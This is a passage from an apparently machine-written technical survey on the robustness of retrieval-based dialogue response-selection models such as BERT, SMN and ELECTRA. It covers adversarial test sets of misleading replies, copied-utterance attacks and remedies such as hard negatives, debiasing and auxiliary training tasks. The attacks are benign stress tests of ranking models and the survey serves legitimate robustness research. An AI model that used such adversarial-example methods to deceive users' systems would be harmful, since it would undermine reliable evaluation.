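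Five annotators wrote 200 conversations, each with two right replies and several wrong ones, and experts reviewed them all. Each test case has a context, one right reply and one wrong one, and the model passes if it gives the right reply the higher score. A model that guessed would pass about 50% of the cases.

The test has 2,220 cases but only 1,110 wrong replies, because each wrong reply appears twice, once with each right reply. The table gives BERT's average score over ten runs of ordinary training. The examples are translations.

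| Type | Cases | Conversation so far | Wrong reply | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 400 | One person is hungry, and the other asks what they want to eat. | "I'm hungry" | 12.9% |
| Negation | 454 | One person advises the other to wrap up because it is freezing. | "Yes, indeed. It's not that cold today." | 36.1% |
| Lexical contradiction | 254 | Someone remarks that it is freezing cold. | "Yes, indeed. It's way too hot out today." | 41.1% |
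| Tense | 158 | One person has seen a film, and the other still wants to. | "You really enjoyed it." | 41.8% |
| Question word | 236 | Someone describes how pretty Jennie looked. | "Who's so pretty?" | 46.1% |
| Topic | 344 | Someone says that the weather is sunny and warm. | "Bring your umbrella with you." | 50.7% |
| Subject and object | 374 | A fan praises the songs of the band BTS. | "Thanks", as if for a compliment | 55.0% |
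| All | 2,220 | | | 39.4% |

The same model scored 86.4% on an ordinary test with ten candidates, nine of them random negatives. On the written test, which had only two candidates, it scored less than half that. Adding more candidates to the written test could only have lowered the score, because each could also have outranked the right reply.

Repetition only partly explains the low overall score. Without those 400 cases, the average would be about 45%, still slightly worse than guessing. A score near 50%, as for topic, suggests that the model cannot distinguish the right reply from the wrong one, while a score well below 50% suggests that it can but tends to choose the wrong one. This happened with repetition, where BERT chose the wrong reply seven times out of eight. The result agrees with the findings of Whang and colleagues, who used a different language and copied utterances automatically.

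BERT's score on negation is harder to explain. The annotators made these wrong replies by adding a negative to a right reply or removing one, so the right and wrong versions share almost all their words. A model that ignored negatives should score close to 50%, but BERT scored 36.1%. Part of the reason may be that each wrong reply is also compared with the other right reply, which can be worded differently. If that reply has less in common with the conversation, the model may rank the negated one higher.

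This test checks over-stability more strictly than Niu and Bansal's negated messages do, because a correct alternative is available and a person has confirmed that the altered reply no longer fits.

Han and colleagues chose kinds of reply that had already caused errors in a working service, and every case contains one, so the 39.4% does not mean that BERT would make a mistake in 60% of real conversations. Some types may also be harder in Korean than in English, because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence and a model has to work out from the context who is doing what. The ten training runs all used the same 200 conversations, so they do not show how much the scores would vary with others. Still, the model also scored poorly on candidates that came from a retrieval system instead of from annotators.

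### English replies written to mislead

DailyDialog++ is the largest English collection of wrong replies written by people. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) built it from the everyday conversations in DailyDialog and described it in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. The dataset has 19,071 contexts with five new right replies each, and 11,429 of these contexts also have five wrong replies written to look relevant.

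Annotators wrote wrong replies by reusing words from the conversation in a sentence that did not answer it. They could also use related words, such as synonyms, opposites or words that often occur with those in the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are "a piece of cake" and that he can do 30 a minute. A right reply is "Start your timer, here we go." The wrong ones include "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" and an instruction to push up the window and look out for a minute. Two other annotators checked each wrong reply and changed or removed any that might be acceptable, and another person made a final check.

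Sai and colleagues used the data to test models that judge whether a reply is suitable. Each model classified five right and five wrong replies per context, one by one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. None of the models in this comparison had trained on the written wrong replies. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the drop in percentage points.

| Model | Random wrong replies | Written wrong replies | Drop |
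|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.4 | 67.6 | 5.8 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 | 60.1 | 14.5 |
| RUBER | 78.2 | 65.0 | 13.2 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| DEB | 88.3 | 66.8 | 21.5 |

The BERT regressor had the smallest drop, perhaps because it compares the reply with a known right answer instead of with the conversation. Words borrowed from the conversation should therefore help a wrong reply less. DEB, a BERT model that Sai and colleagues trained on 727 million pairs of messages and replies from Reddit, had the largest drop. Both tests used the same right replies, and DEB recognised 87.9% of them, so its drop came entirely from the wrong replies. Given the accuracies in the table, DEB must have accepted about 11% of the random wrong replies and about 54% of the written ones.

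More training data helped much less with the written replies than with the random ones. Before any training on DailyDialog++, training on Reddit conversations raised BERT's accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% on random wrong replies, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% on written ones. Training on DailyDialog++ with random negatives then raised these to 88.3% and 66.8%. Testing only on random replies would have greatly overstated the benefit of the Reddit data.

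Lee and colleagues tested response selection with one right reply and five wrong ones per context, so guessing would give 16.7% recall at 1. They used joint-input models trained with random negatives. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text.

| Model | R6@1, random wrong replies | R6@1, written wrong replies | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 67.4 | 19.1 |
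| RoBERTa | 87.9 | 65.8 | 22.1 |
| ELECTRA | 89.3 | 70.5 | 18.8 |

Gupta and colleagues measured a similar drop for a poly-encoder, from 84.9% to 68.4%, and here their recall and MRR figures are consistent with each other.

Five carefully written wrong replies lowered recall much less than a single copied utterance, so more human effort does not necessarily produce a stronger attack. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the written replies lowered BERT's recall by 19 points on DailyDialog++, while one copy lowered a model's recall by 50 points on Persona-Chat. The datasets and the number of training examples differ, so this comparison is only approximate. But a written reply reuses just a few words from the conversation, often in a different sense, as in the "piece of cake" example, whereas a copy repeats a whole utterance.

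The written replies do reveal more kinds of mistakes. Gupta and colleagues sorted the wrong replies that models accepted in 200 contexts from DailyDialog++. Among these, a model trained with random negatives most often accepted replies that did not directly address what the other person had said or that contained contradictory or irrelevant details. Gupta and colleagues also describe a mistake outside the seven Korean types, a relevant reply from the wrong speaker. When an interviewer asks a job applicant what starting salary they expect, one such reply promises extra pay for overtime, which only the employer could offer.

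DailyDialog++ is much easier for large language models. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked several of them to classify the dataset's right replies and the wrong replies written for it. GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, rejected 97.4% of the wrong replies, compared with about 46% for DEB in the earlier test, but it accepted only 80.4% of the right ones. Claude 3 and Gemini showed almost the same pattern. GPT-3.5 rejected 91.0% of the wrong replies and accepted just 59.4% of the right ones.

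Zhao and colleagues say that models reject some correct replies because a conversation allows many different good answers. A model may reject a suitable reply because it differs from the one the model would have predicted. GPT-4's recall on these candidates could be higher than 80.4% in response selection, where a correct reply only has to outscore the wrong ones.

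## Why do models rely on words shared by conversation and reply?

The main explanation is that training with random negatives teaches models to treat shared words as a sign of a good reply. A true reply usually stays on the conversation's topic, while a random negative usually does not. Shared words therefore distinguish the two so well that a model gains little from learning anything else. Gupta and colleagues give this as the reason models confuse a similar reply with a suitable one. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, but little of it separates the effect of random negatives from other possible causes, such as BERT's pretraining.

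### How random negatives could teach the shortcut

*Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clothes shop. A customer asks how non-woven fabric differs from pure cotton. The random negative reply is a request to check a shipping address, and the model correctly rejects it. But the model accepts "Non-woven clothes are out of stock now", which repeats the customer's words without answering the question. A model that relied only on shared words would make the same choices.

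An invented example shows how strong this cue can be. Suppose that 60% of true replies share a rare word with the context, such as "fdisk", but only 10% of random negatives do. By Bayes' rule, finding such a word changes the odds that a reply is the true one as follows:

new odds = old odds × 0.60 / 0.10 = old odds × 6.

The Ubuntu training set has one random negative for each true reply, so the odds start at 1 to 1. One shared rare word raises them to 6 to 1, an 86% probability that the reply is the true one. If each shared rare word were independent evidence, two would raise the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. With no shared rare word, the probability would be 31%.

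An utterance copied from the context shares all its words with it. If the copy contains a rare word, it always gets the sixfold bonus, while a true reply gets it only 60% of the time. A copy with three rare words would get the bonus three times, for odds of 216 to 1.

This cue alone would produce a respectable test score. Imagine a rule that picks at random among the candidates that share a rare word, or among all ten if none do. With the same invented percentages and nine independent random negatives, its R10@1 would be

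0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) + 0.4 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.41.

The first term covers contexts where the true reply shares a rare word, and the second covers those where no candidate does. Replacing one random negative with a copy that contains a rare word would reduce the score to about 23%. A rule that counted shared words would do even worse, because the copy would usually share the most words.

The training loss does little to correct the shortcut. For each pair of context and reply, the size of the correction depends on g − y, the difference between the score and the label, so a random negative that already scores 0.02 has little effect. A copied utterance labelled as wrong and scored 0.90 would have 45 times as much effect on the model's raw output, but random sampling almost never supplies one.

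Random sampling also selects common, uninformative replies as negatives more often than rare, informative ones, as *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (2018) points out. A model can learn little about a technical conversation from rejecting "thanks" or "ok", and sometimes either would have been a reasonable reply.

### Evidence from plain word matching

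TF-IDF scores replies only by the words they share with the context. If shared words distinguish true replies from random ones, it should do well on Ubuntu, where the wrong candidates are random, and worse on Douban and E-commerce, where a search engine selected them. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of SMN, a neural model.

| Test | Source of wrong candidates | TF-IDF R10@1 | TF-IDF R10@2 | TF-IDF R10@5 | SMN R10@1 |
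|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | random | 41.0 | 54.5 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| E-commerce | search | 15.9 | 25.6 | 47.7 | 45.3 |
| Douban | search | 9.6 | 17.2 | 40.5 | 23.3 |
| Random guessing | | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

Both searches used the last utterance plus five keywords as the query, but the resulting tests differ. For Douban, Wu and colleagues took all ten candidates, including the right replies, from a search of 15 million pairs of posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Word overlap should help little when the same search selected every candidate, and TF-IDF did no better than guessing.

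Another measure confirms this. TF-IDF ranked a correct reply first in 18.0% of Douban contexts, and guessing would do so about 18% of the time. The search found about 1,180 correct replies, and 667 contexts remained after the researchers removed those with no correct reply or no wrong one. That is about 1.8 correct replies for every ten candidates.

For E-commerce, Zhang and colleagues kept the shop assistant's actual reply and used the search only to find wrong ones. This should put TF-IDF at a disadvantage, because only the wrong candidates had to match the query. It still scored 15.9%, somewhat above chance. Real replies do reuse the conversation's words, so a model should give some weight to overlap, but not so much that it chooses a wrong reply because it repeats the question.

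The source of the wrong candidates probably explains much of the gap between Ubuntu and the other two corpora, but the comparison does not prove it, because the corpora also differ in other ways. Ubuntu chat is in English and full of command names, rare words that a helper often has to repeat, while the other two corpora are in Chinese and cover different subjects. Utterance length is a less likely explanation. Douban utterances average about 21 words in the test set, nearly twice as many as Ubuntu's, and more words should create more chances for overlap.

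A cleaner test would keep the Ubuntu conversations and replace the random negatives with similar replies. When Lowe and colleagues introduced the corpus in 2015, they similarly suggested choosing wrong replies that resemble the true one, so that a model would need a finer grasp of meaning than one that "naively picks replies with the most words in common".

### Do the models use more than shared words?

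A model trained on random negatives can learn more than exact word matching, as SMN's score on Douban shows. The Douban training set uses random negatives, as Ubuntu's does, but all the test candidates came from a search. SMN still ranked a correct reply first in 39.7% of test contexts, more than twice as often as TF-IDF, so some of what it learned also worked on those candidates.

The model may have learned to match related words, such as "unzip" and "extract", as well as identical ones. Wu and colleagues tested a version of SMN that used only the grid of similarities between individual words. Its R10@1 on Ubuntu was 70.4%, compared with 72.3% for the full model. A version that used only the grid comparing short stretches of text scored 71.5%. Word similarity is therefore enough for most of SMN's accuracy, although the network can also use the pattern of matches within a sentence. The experiment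 does not show how much the full model depends on either grid, because each can largely replace the other.

The shortcut may therefore be a preference for replies on the same topic, with shared words as its clearest sign. Whang and colleagues describe it as a preference for "semantically related" replies. Their attack cannot show whether models rely on shared words or shared meaning, because an utterance copied from the context has both. Replacing the copy with a paraphrase that uses few of the same words would help distinguish the two.

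Early models sometimes made too little use of shared words. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2017), in *Training End-to-End Dialogue Systems*, had three graduate students examine 100 errors made by an LSTM dual encoder on the second version of the Ubuntu corpus. In 11, the model missed an important word that the true reply repeated from the context. The researchers suggest that wrong replies in training also share common words with the context, so the model had not learned which shared words matter. The model may also have missed these words because a dual encoder compresses the whole context into one vector, which can lose individual words. Overall, the model scored 55.2%, only 6.4 points more than TF-IDF.

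These were all errors, so they don't show how often the model relied on a shared word and got the answer right. But they suggest that random negatives produce a stronger shortcut in some models than in others.

### What happens when training uses different wrong replies?

If random negatives cause the problem, changing them should change what a model learns. Li, Tao and colleagues (2019) varied the wrong replies used to train an LSTM dual encoder, SMN and DAM, and tested the models on Ubuntu and Douban. Their paper, *Sampling Matters!*, is separate from the attack study of the same year.

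The usual method draws one random negative per context and keeps it throughout training. For the alternatives, the researchers drew a new pool of ten random replies for each context in every pass through the data, then chose one of them in one of these ways:

- **Redrawn random** picks any reply from the pool.
- **Easiest** picks the reply to which the current model gives the lowest score.
- **Hardest** picks the one with the highest score.
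- **Semi-hard** picks the reply whose score is closest to a fixed distance α below the true reply's. It minimises |g(U, r⁺) − g(U, r⁻) − α|, with α = 0.07.
- **Decay-hard** starts with a distance of about 0.1 and shrinks it during training, so the wrong replies become harder.

The table gives R10@1 on Ubuntu in percent, using the better of two versions of decay-hard.

| Wrong replies in training | LSTM | SMN | DAM |
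|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random | 63.8 | 72.6 | 76.7 |
| Redrawn random | 69.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Easiest | 56.1 | 56.9 | 72.1 |
| Hardest | 57.9 | 66.7 | 73.6 |
| Decay-hard | 70.3 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| Semi-hard | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.5 |

Semi-hard sampling did best, but much of the improvement came from redrawing the negatives, which gave the models more random replies to train on. SMN gained 3.6 points, 2.7 from redrawing and 0.9 from choosing semi-hard negatives. The corresponding gains were 5.3 and 1.5 points for the LSTM, and 1.0 and 0.8 for DAM. On Douban, semi-hard sampling raised DAM's R10@1 from 25.4% to 27.9%, with 0.7 of the 2.5 points coming from redrawing.

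SMN scored 18.4 points lower when trained with the easiest wrong replies than with randomly chosen replies from the same kind of pool. This fits the main explanation, because the model learns little from wrong replies it already rejects.

Training on the hardest replies also worked badly, probably because some of them were acceptable. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and a rough calculation supports it. People accepted about 3.3% of the random Douban replies that Fu and colleagues showed them. At that rate, 28% of pools of ten would contain at least one acceptable reply. A good model would tend to give that reply the highest score, and training would then label it as wrong.

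Semi-hard sampling avoids some of these cases. If the true reply scores 0.90 and the best reply in the pool scores 0.40, both methods choose the one scoring 0.40. They differ only when a reply in the pool scores close to the true one or above it. Suppose the true reply is a vague "ok" that scores 0.30, and the pool contains replies that score 0.60 and 0.20. The hardest method picks the reply scoring 0.60, which may well be suitable, while the semi-hard method picks the one scoring 0.20.

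These experiments show that the choice of wrong replies affects accuracy, but not that it changes how much a model relies on shared words. Li and colleagues did not attack their models, and they chose wrong replies by score rather than by overlap with the context. Even the hardest of these came from small random pools, so many would still have been off-topic.

Penha and Hauff (2022), in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, searched the entire collection of replies for harder negatives. Their models also had to find the right reply in the whole collection instead of a set of ten. Training on the harder negatives made the models less accurate than training on random ones, and they found evidence that this was largely due to mislabelled replies. Random negatives are often too easy, but they are usually wrong replies.

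### Could BERT's pretraining be responsible?

BERT's original training included next-sentence prediction, in which the model had to decide whether one passage followed another or came from a different document. A change of topic often reveals the answer, as it does in response selection with random negatives. Whang and colleagues suggest that this task made BERT favour related sentences over true continuations. ELECTRA's training did not include this task, which might explain why it kept more of its accuracy when a copied utterance was among the candidates.

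Whang and colleagues also offer another explanation, which is that learning to detect words replaced by a smaller network may have taught ELECTRA to represent context more precisely. They did not train two models that differed only in whether they used next-sentence prediction, so both explanations remain conjectures.

Other results suggest that next-sentence prediction does not play a large role. Post-training BERT further on this task with Ubuntu chat barely changed its score under the copying attack. If the task were a major cause, RoBERTa, which was pretrained without it, should have done better than BERT on misleading replies, but it scored slightly lower on the wrong replies that people wrote for DailyDialog++. SMN and DAM, which have no such pretraining, also did much worse when the test candidates contained extra words from the context.

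The problem seems to come at least partly from training on response selection itself. Whang and colleagues report that the ordinary models' scores on the attacked test tended to fall as this training continued. Pretraining alone would not obviously explain why the problem grew while the models learned to reject random negatives. This is some of the best evidence for the main explanation, although the researchers did not repeat the training with other wrong replies for comparison.

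### Does joining the turns make it worse?

BERT-based models usually process all the turns of a conversation as one long text. Whang and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to represent how individual utterances relate to each other and to the reply. A model that made little use of the boundaries between turns might score a reply higher for matching something said much earlier, even if the topic had since changed.

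Models that match each turn separately make similar mistakes, so joining the turns cannot be the only cause. SMN and DAM work this way, and both scored the coupon reply above the right answer about nut clips. Yuan and colleagues attribute that error to the coupon reply's overlap with earlier turns, which added up to a higher score. Matching turns separately does not prevent this error if the model then adds up matches from turns that no longer matter.

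Wu and colleagues found another such error in SMN. A speaker refuses to buy a pair of running shoes because they are fake, and the other person asks whether that is the only reason. SMN gave a high score to "It is not a fake. I just worry about the date of manufacture", which stays on topic but contradicts what the speaker said.

The coupon error is weaker evidence against random negatives as an explanation than against joined turns, because accounts of the E-commerce training data conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe using a search engine to add wrong replies, apparently for training as well as testing, but Qiu and colleagues say the training negatives were random. If the training negatives came from a search, SMN and DAM made this error even though they had trained on wrong replies that resembled the conversation.

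The effect of joining the turns remains untested. Measuring it would require training two versions of a model on the same wrong replies, one with joined turns and one with separate turns, and then attacking both.

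## Does training on harder examples make the models robust?

Training on harder examples can make a model much better at resisting the kind of attack it trained on. Lee and colleagues added wrong replies written by GPT-3, a large language model, to BERT's training data. BERT's recall at 1 on misleading replies written by people then rose from 67.4% to 93.7%, with no loss on random wrong replies. Few researchers have tested how far such gains carry over to other attacks, so this is less clear. Some models that improved on an unfamiliar attack still did no better than chance at choosing the right reply over a misleading one.

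### Training on the attack itself

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy. The developer attacks the model on its own training conversations, collects the altered versions that fool it, and adds them to the training data with their original labels. In the earlier example, the developer would add the message with "disk" instead of "drive" and keep the question about fdisk marked as the right reply.

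Li and colleagues, whose attacks greatly reduced recall on Ubuntu, also trained models on their adversarial examples. They report in their abstract that this "significantly" improved robustness, but they give no figure there for the gain or for any change in ordinary recall.

How much a gain in robustness means depends on how the researchers measured it. They can test the retrained model on altered conversations saved from the first attack, or attack it again from scratch. The second test is harder because the attacker can look for changes the model has not learned to handle, such as replacing "disk" with "device".

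Adversarial training also depends on the edits being valid. If an edit changes the meaning but the label stays the same, the model learns to ignore a change that matters. Training may then reduce over-sensitivity only by increasing over-stability.

### Using the user's message as a wrong reply

Fedorenko and colleagues wanted to stop Replika's chatbot from repeating the user, so they allowed the user's own message to serve as a wrong reply in training. For a message c, its true reply r⁺ and a wrong reply r⁻, their model minimises

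max(0, 0.05 − g(c, r⁺) + g(c, r⁻)),

which is zero once the true reply leads by at least 0.05. For each message, the training procedure picks the highest-scoring wrong candidate in the current batch that scores below the true reply by no more than 0.05. Up to half of the wrong replies in a batch were copies of the message.

The table compares this method with random negatives, with the exact-match filter described earlier, and with hard negatives drawn only from real replies.

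| Method | Candidates ranked above the user's own message, on average | True reply in top two | True reply in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random negatives | 0.9 | 18% | 45% |
| Random negatives, with filter | message removed | 26% | 48% |
| Hard negatives from replies | 0.5 | 23% | 54% |
| Hard negatives from replies and messages | 19.4 | 29% | 53% |

Training with hard negatives drawn only from replies made the echoing worse and increased the message's average lead over the true reply from 0.15 to 0.25. The model was trained on difficult replies, but not on the kind of example that caused the echoing.

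With messages included, the user's own message fell to about 20th place among roughly 1,000 candidates. For "What is the purpose of dying?", the top candidate was "To have a life" instead of the question. The model did not reject all repetition, since "Hello" still ranked third among the replies to "Hello". This suggests it learned something more flexible than the filter, although Fedorenko and colleagues give only examples of how it handled near-copies.

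The message still scored 0.09 higher than the true reply on average. The selection rule may be partly responsible. If the true reply scores 0.60, a copy that scores 0.58 can be used in training as a wrong reply, but one that scores 0.75 cannot. Fedorenko and colleagues excluded these cases because the hardest wrong replies tend to disrupt training, but this meant that the model was not trained on copies that outscored the true reply.

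### Generating misleading replies

People can write more varied wrong replies, but paying them is expensive. Gupta and colleagues developed two automatic methods, both based on the small language model GPT-2.

**Mask-and-fill** starts with either a true reply, an utterance from the conversation, or a reply found by a search. It blanks out at least two stretches and has the language model fill them in as though the reply belonged to a different, randomly chosen conversation. A reply about enjoying a hotel stay might become one about enjoying "the marriage". To avoid producing another good reply by accident, the method bars the original words and makes closely related words 100 times less likely.

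**Keyword-guided generation** takes one to three keywords from the real conversation and has the model use them in a reply to a random conversation. For example, when someone asks how long it took to get a licence, the method might produce "We will bring our license and documents." In the Key-sem version, each keyword has a 50% chance of being replaced by a related word, so the wrong replies can share the conversation's subject without repeating its words.

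In their method, PNEG, Lee and colleagues instead give GPT-3 several conversations from DailyDialog++ with the misleading replies people wrote for them, then prompt it to write similar replies to a new conversation. They compared PNEG with the other methods by training each model on one right reply, five random wrong replies and five wrong replies from the source in the table's first column. The table gives recall at 1 as a percentage, with six candidate replies per context.

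| Source of the other five wrong replies | BERT, random test | BERT, written test | ELECTRA, random test | ELECTRA, written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.5 | 67.4 | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| Semi-hard sampling | 88.1 | 67.2 | 90.8 | 73.0 |
| Search engine (BM25) | 84.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Key-sem | 86.4 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Mask-and-fill | 86.9 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3 (PNEG) | 86.7 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
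| People | 87.0 | 95.4 | 89.6 | 96.7 |

Li and colleagues had raised scores on the ordinary Ubuntu test with semi-hard sampling. Lee and colleagues used a simplified version that chose the replies once, before training. It did best on random wrong replies but helped little or not at all on written ones. Despite the simplification, the result suggests that a model can improve on the ordinary test without relying any less on similarity to the conversation.

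The other methods all brought large gains on the written test, but their effect on scores with random wrong replies varied. With PNEG, BERT lost nothing and ELECTRA lost 2.0 points. With BM25, BERT lost 2.0 points and ELECTRA lost 4.0.

PNEG's lead over the other automatic methods partly reflects a closer match between training and testing, because its prompts contain human-written wrong replies from the same collection as the test. Recall on the written test was 93.8% when the prompts drew on only nine example conversations, compared with 94.1% when they drew on all 9,259. The search and Gupta and colleagues' two methods used no human-written wrong replies, so BERT's gains of 17 to 18 points with them are better evidence that it learned something general. Key-sem's gain is weaker evidence than the others, though, because it creates wrong replies in nearly the same way as the human writers,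 who also reused words from the conversation or related ones.

The model's design seems to limit the benefit. Gupta and colleagues trained a poly-encoder, which compares context and reply in less detail than BERT with joint input. Its recall on the written test rose from 68.4% to 75.8% with mask-and-fill, 78.8% with Key-sem and 84.7% with human-written replies. BERT reached 95.4% with human-written replies. On random wrong replies, the same training lowered the poly-encoder's recall from 84.9% to between 82.1% and 83.1%.

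### Do the gains carry over to other kinds of wrong reply?

Lee and colleagues' test on Persona-Chat comes closest to answering this question. They trained models on generated or retrieved replies and attacked them by inserting an utterance copied from the conversation. The table gives recall at 1 in percent.

| Wrong replies added in training | Random test | Test with a copied utterance |
|---|---|---|
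| Random | 81.5 | 31.6 |
| Semi-hard sampling | 81.4 | 33.8 |
| Search engine (BM25) | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| GPT-3 (PNEG) | 77.4 | 68.4 |

PNEG more than doubled recall under an attack that it did not imitate directly, even though its examples came from another dataset. It also lowered ordinary recall by 4.1 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such copies appear. If a share q of conversations has a copied utterance among its candidates, the overall change in recall, in points, is

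36.8q − 4.1(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above about 10%. A system with fewer copies would do better with random negatives, at least by this measure.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their models' scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them produced or chosen by dialogue systems. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.296 for a BERT model trained on random negatives, 0.338 with mask-and-fill and 0.382 with Key-sem. Training on human-written misleading replies gave 0.348, lower than Key-sem, although it had produced the best results on the written test. Some of its advantage on that test therefore probably came from training on the same kind of reply that the test used. The comparison with human ratings measures how well a model judges individual replies, so it does not show how often the model would choose the right one.

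Qiu and colleagues compared generated wrong replies with candidates that a search engine had selected. They first garbled each conversation by moving its last turn or replacing its last two or three turns with random ones. A language model then wrote several replies to the garbled version, some of which had to include a keyword from the original. The researchers kept the reply to which the model assigned the lowest probability given the original conversation.

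After training on E-commerce data with one such reply added per context, BERT had an R10@1 of 66.1%, compared with 61.4% when the added reply was random. On Douban, whose test candidates also come from a search, BERT scored 28.2%, almost the same as the published 28.0%. Neither test included a deliberate attack.

In the same experiment, BERT's score on E-commerce fell to 43.1% when the language model wrote replies to the original, ungarbled conversation. Many of those replies were probably good answers that the training labelled as wrong. Without the final selection step, the score was 62.2%, so garbling the conversation was the main thing keeping good replies out.

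Later work has not settled whether robustness transfers to other kinds of wrong replies. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues added generated misleading replies to both the training and test sets of Persona-Chat and Topical-Chat. The generation instructions called for irrelevant replies that reused words from the conversation. A model that does well on such a test has learned to recognise wrong replies made this way, but might still fail on copied utterances or on replies that get a tense or a speaker wrong.

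### Teaching the model how conversations fit together

Whang and colleagues left the wrong replies as they were and gave the model three additional tasks. Each task uses five consecutive utterances from a conversation:

- **Insertion** removes one utterance, and the model has to find which of the five gaps it came from.
- **Deletion** adds an utterance from another conversation, and the model has to find the intruder among the six.
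- **Search** shuffles the first four utterances, and the model has to find the one that came just before the fifth.

A special marker stands at each possible answer. The model computes a vector for each marker and uses it to estimate the probability that this is the right place. The total loss adds up the four tasks with equal weight:

L = L(selection) + L(insertion) + L(deletion) + L(search).

The tasks need no human labels because the original conversation supplies the answers. Insertion and search should discourage a model from relying on topic alone, since all their utterances come from the same conversation. Deletion is more like ordinary training, because the utterance to be deleted comes from another conversation and will usually be off-topic.

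The table gives R10@1 on Ubuntu in percent, before and after adding the three tasks.

| Model | Ordinary test | Test with a copied utterance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0 → 84.3 | 19.9 → 31.0 |
| BERT, post-trained | 86.2 → 87.5 | 20.3 → 36.3 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6 → 85.4 | 30.4 → 39.7 |
| ELECTRA, post-trained | 86.1 → 87.5 | 32.9 → 43.7 |
| Average | 84.2 → 86.2 | 25.9 → 37.7 |

Every model improved on both tests, although none had trained on copied utterances as wrong replies. As training continued, scores on the attacked test also tended to rise, whereas they had tended to fall without the extra tasks. This is good evidence that the models learned something that carries over to an unfamiliar attack.

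The models remained easy to fool. The best one scored 87.5% on the ordinary test and 43.7% with a copied utterance among the candidates. This is about what it would have scored by choosing at random between the copy and the true reply whenever it would otherwise have been right. PNEG brought a much larger gain against copied utterances on Persona-Chat, although the datasets and the number of candidates differ.

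It is unclear which task protects against copying, because Whang and colleagues tested the tasks separately only on the ordinary Ubuntu test. ELECTRA's score on that test rose from 82.6% to 84.8% with deletion alone, 83.6% with insertion and 83.4% with search. Deletion may have helped most because the ordinary test, like the deletion task, requires the model to reject utterances from other conversations. The order could be different under attack.

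### Discounting shared words

Han and colleagues, who wrote the Korean test with seven kinds of plausible mistake, tried to remove the reliance on shared words directly. They first trained a very simple model whose only inputs were the reply's Jaccard similarity to the whole context and to the last utterance. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. They then trained BERT to predict what this overlap model could not.

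If p_b is the overlap model's prediction and p_d is BERT's, the loss for a pair with label y is

−log p_b(y) − log p_d(y) + log [ p_b(0) p_d(0) + p_b(1) p_d(1) ].

This is the cross-entropy of the two predictions combined. This stage trains BERT and keeps the overlap model fixed. When the system is in use, BERT alone selects the replies.

The method makes BERT learn most from cases where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Suppose a reply repeats many of the customer's words, so the overlap model gives it a 90% chance of being right. If BERT is undecided, at 50%, the combined prediction is also 90%. The remaining error is 0.1 if the reply is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so a wrong reply has nine times as much effect on BERT's output. In ordinary training, the error would be 0.5 in both cases.

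Han and colleagues tested this debiasing method alone and together with Whang and colleagues' three tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top candidate was right.

| Training | Random wrong replies, ten candidates | Written wrong replies, two candidates | Retrieved replies, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| Debiasing | 85.4 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
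| Extra tasks | 87.5 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
| Both | 87.0 | 47.2 | 40.4 |

The two remedies seem to help in different ways, since their gains on the written test roughly add up. Debiasing lowered the score on the ordinary test by 1.0 point when used alone and by 0.5 when used with the extra tasks. Even with both, BERT scored lower on the written test than the 50% that guessing would achieve. About 44% of the retrieved replies were suitable, so the best score in the last column is also slightly below chance.

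Much of the improvement came from one type of mistake, repeated utterances. With both remedies, the score on this type rose from 12.9% to 40.0%, which accounts for 4.9 points of the overall 7.8-point gain. The average score on the other six types rose only from about 45% to 49%. Among these, the score on replies that confused subject and object rose from 55.0% to 63.9%, mostly because of the extra tasks, and the score on replies that asked for information already given did not improve.

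This pattern makes sense because a copied utterance has the highest possible overlap with its source, and overlap is what the simple model measures. Overlap is little help in detecting a reply that adds "not" to the right answer's words, and results on negation improved only from 36.1% to 38.5%. Improving them further would probably require training examples in which the negation determines whether the reply is correct.

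### Training on altered conversations

The remedies so far mainly address misleading replies. Researchers have also trained models on altered conversations that keep the same correct reply, to make the models less sensitive to changes in the context.

*Data Augmentation for Neural Online Chat Response Selection* (Du and Black, 2018) alters conversations in two simple ways. Permutation swaps two neighbouring messages, and flipping splits a message near its middle and reverses the order of the halves. The model combines the original and altered versions when it scores a reply, both in training and in use. A penalty on the distance between the versions' vectors encourages similar representations.

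On Ubuntu, permutation and flipping each raised an LSTM dual encoder's recall at 1 from 65.5% to 68.5%. Permutation hardly changed SMN's recall (70.5% to 70.7%), but flipping raised it to 71.6%. Du and Black did not attack their models. If an attacker swapped the same two messages, the model would receive the same two versions in opposite roles, which should weaken the attack. There is less reason to expect protection against typing errors or missing turns.

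DialAug, the training method from Poddar and colleagues, adds a second objective. A BERT dual encoder learns to pick the true reply for both the original context and an altered one. At the same time, a contrastive loss draws together the vectors of the original context, the altered context and the true reply, and separates them from those of other conversations in the batch. The total loss is

L = L(ranking) + 0.5 L(contrastive).

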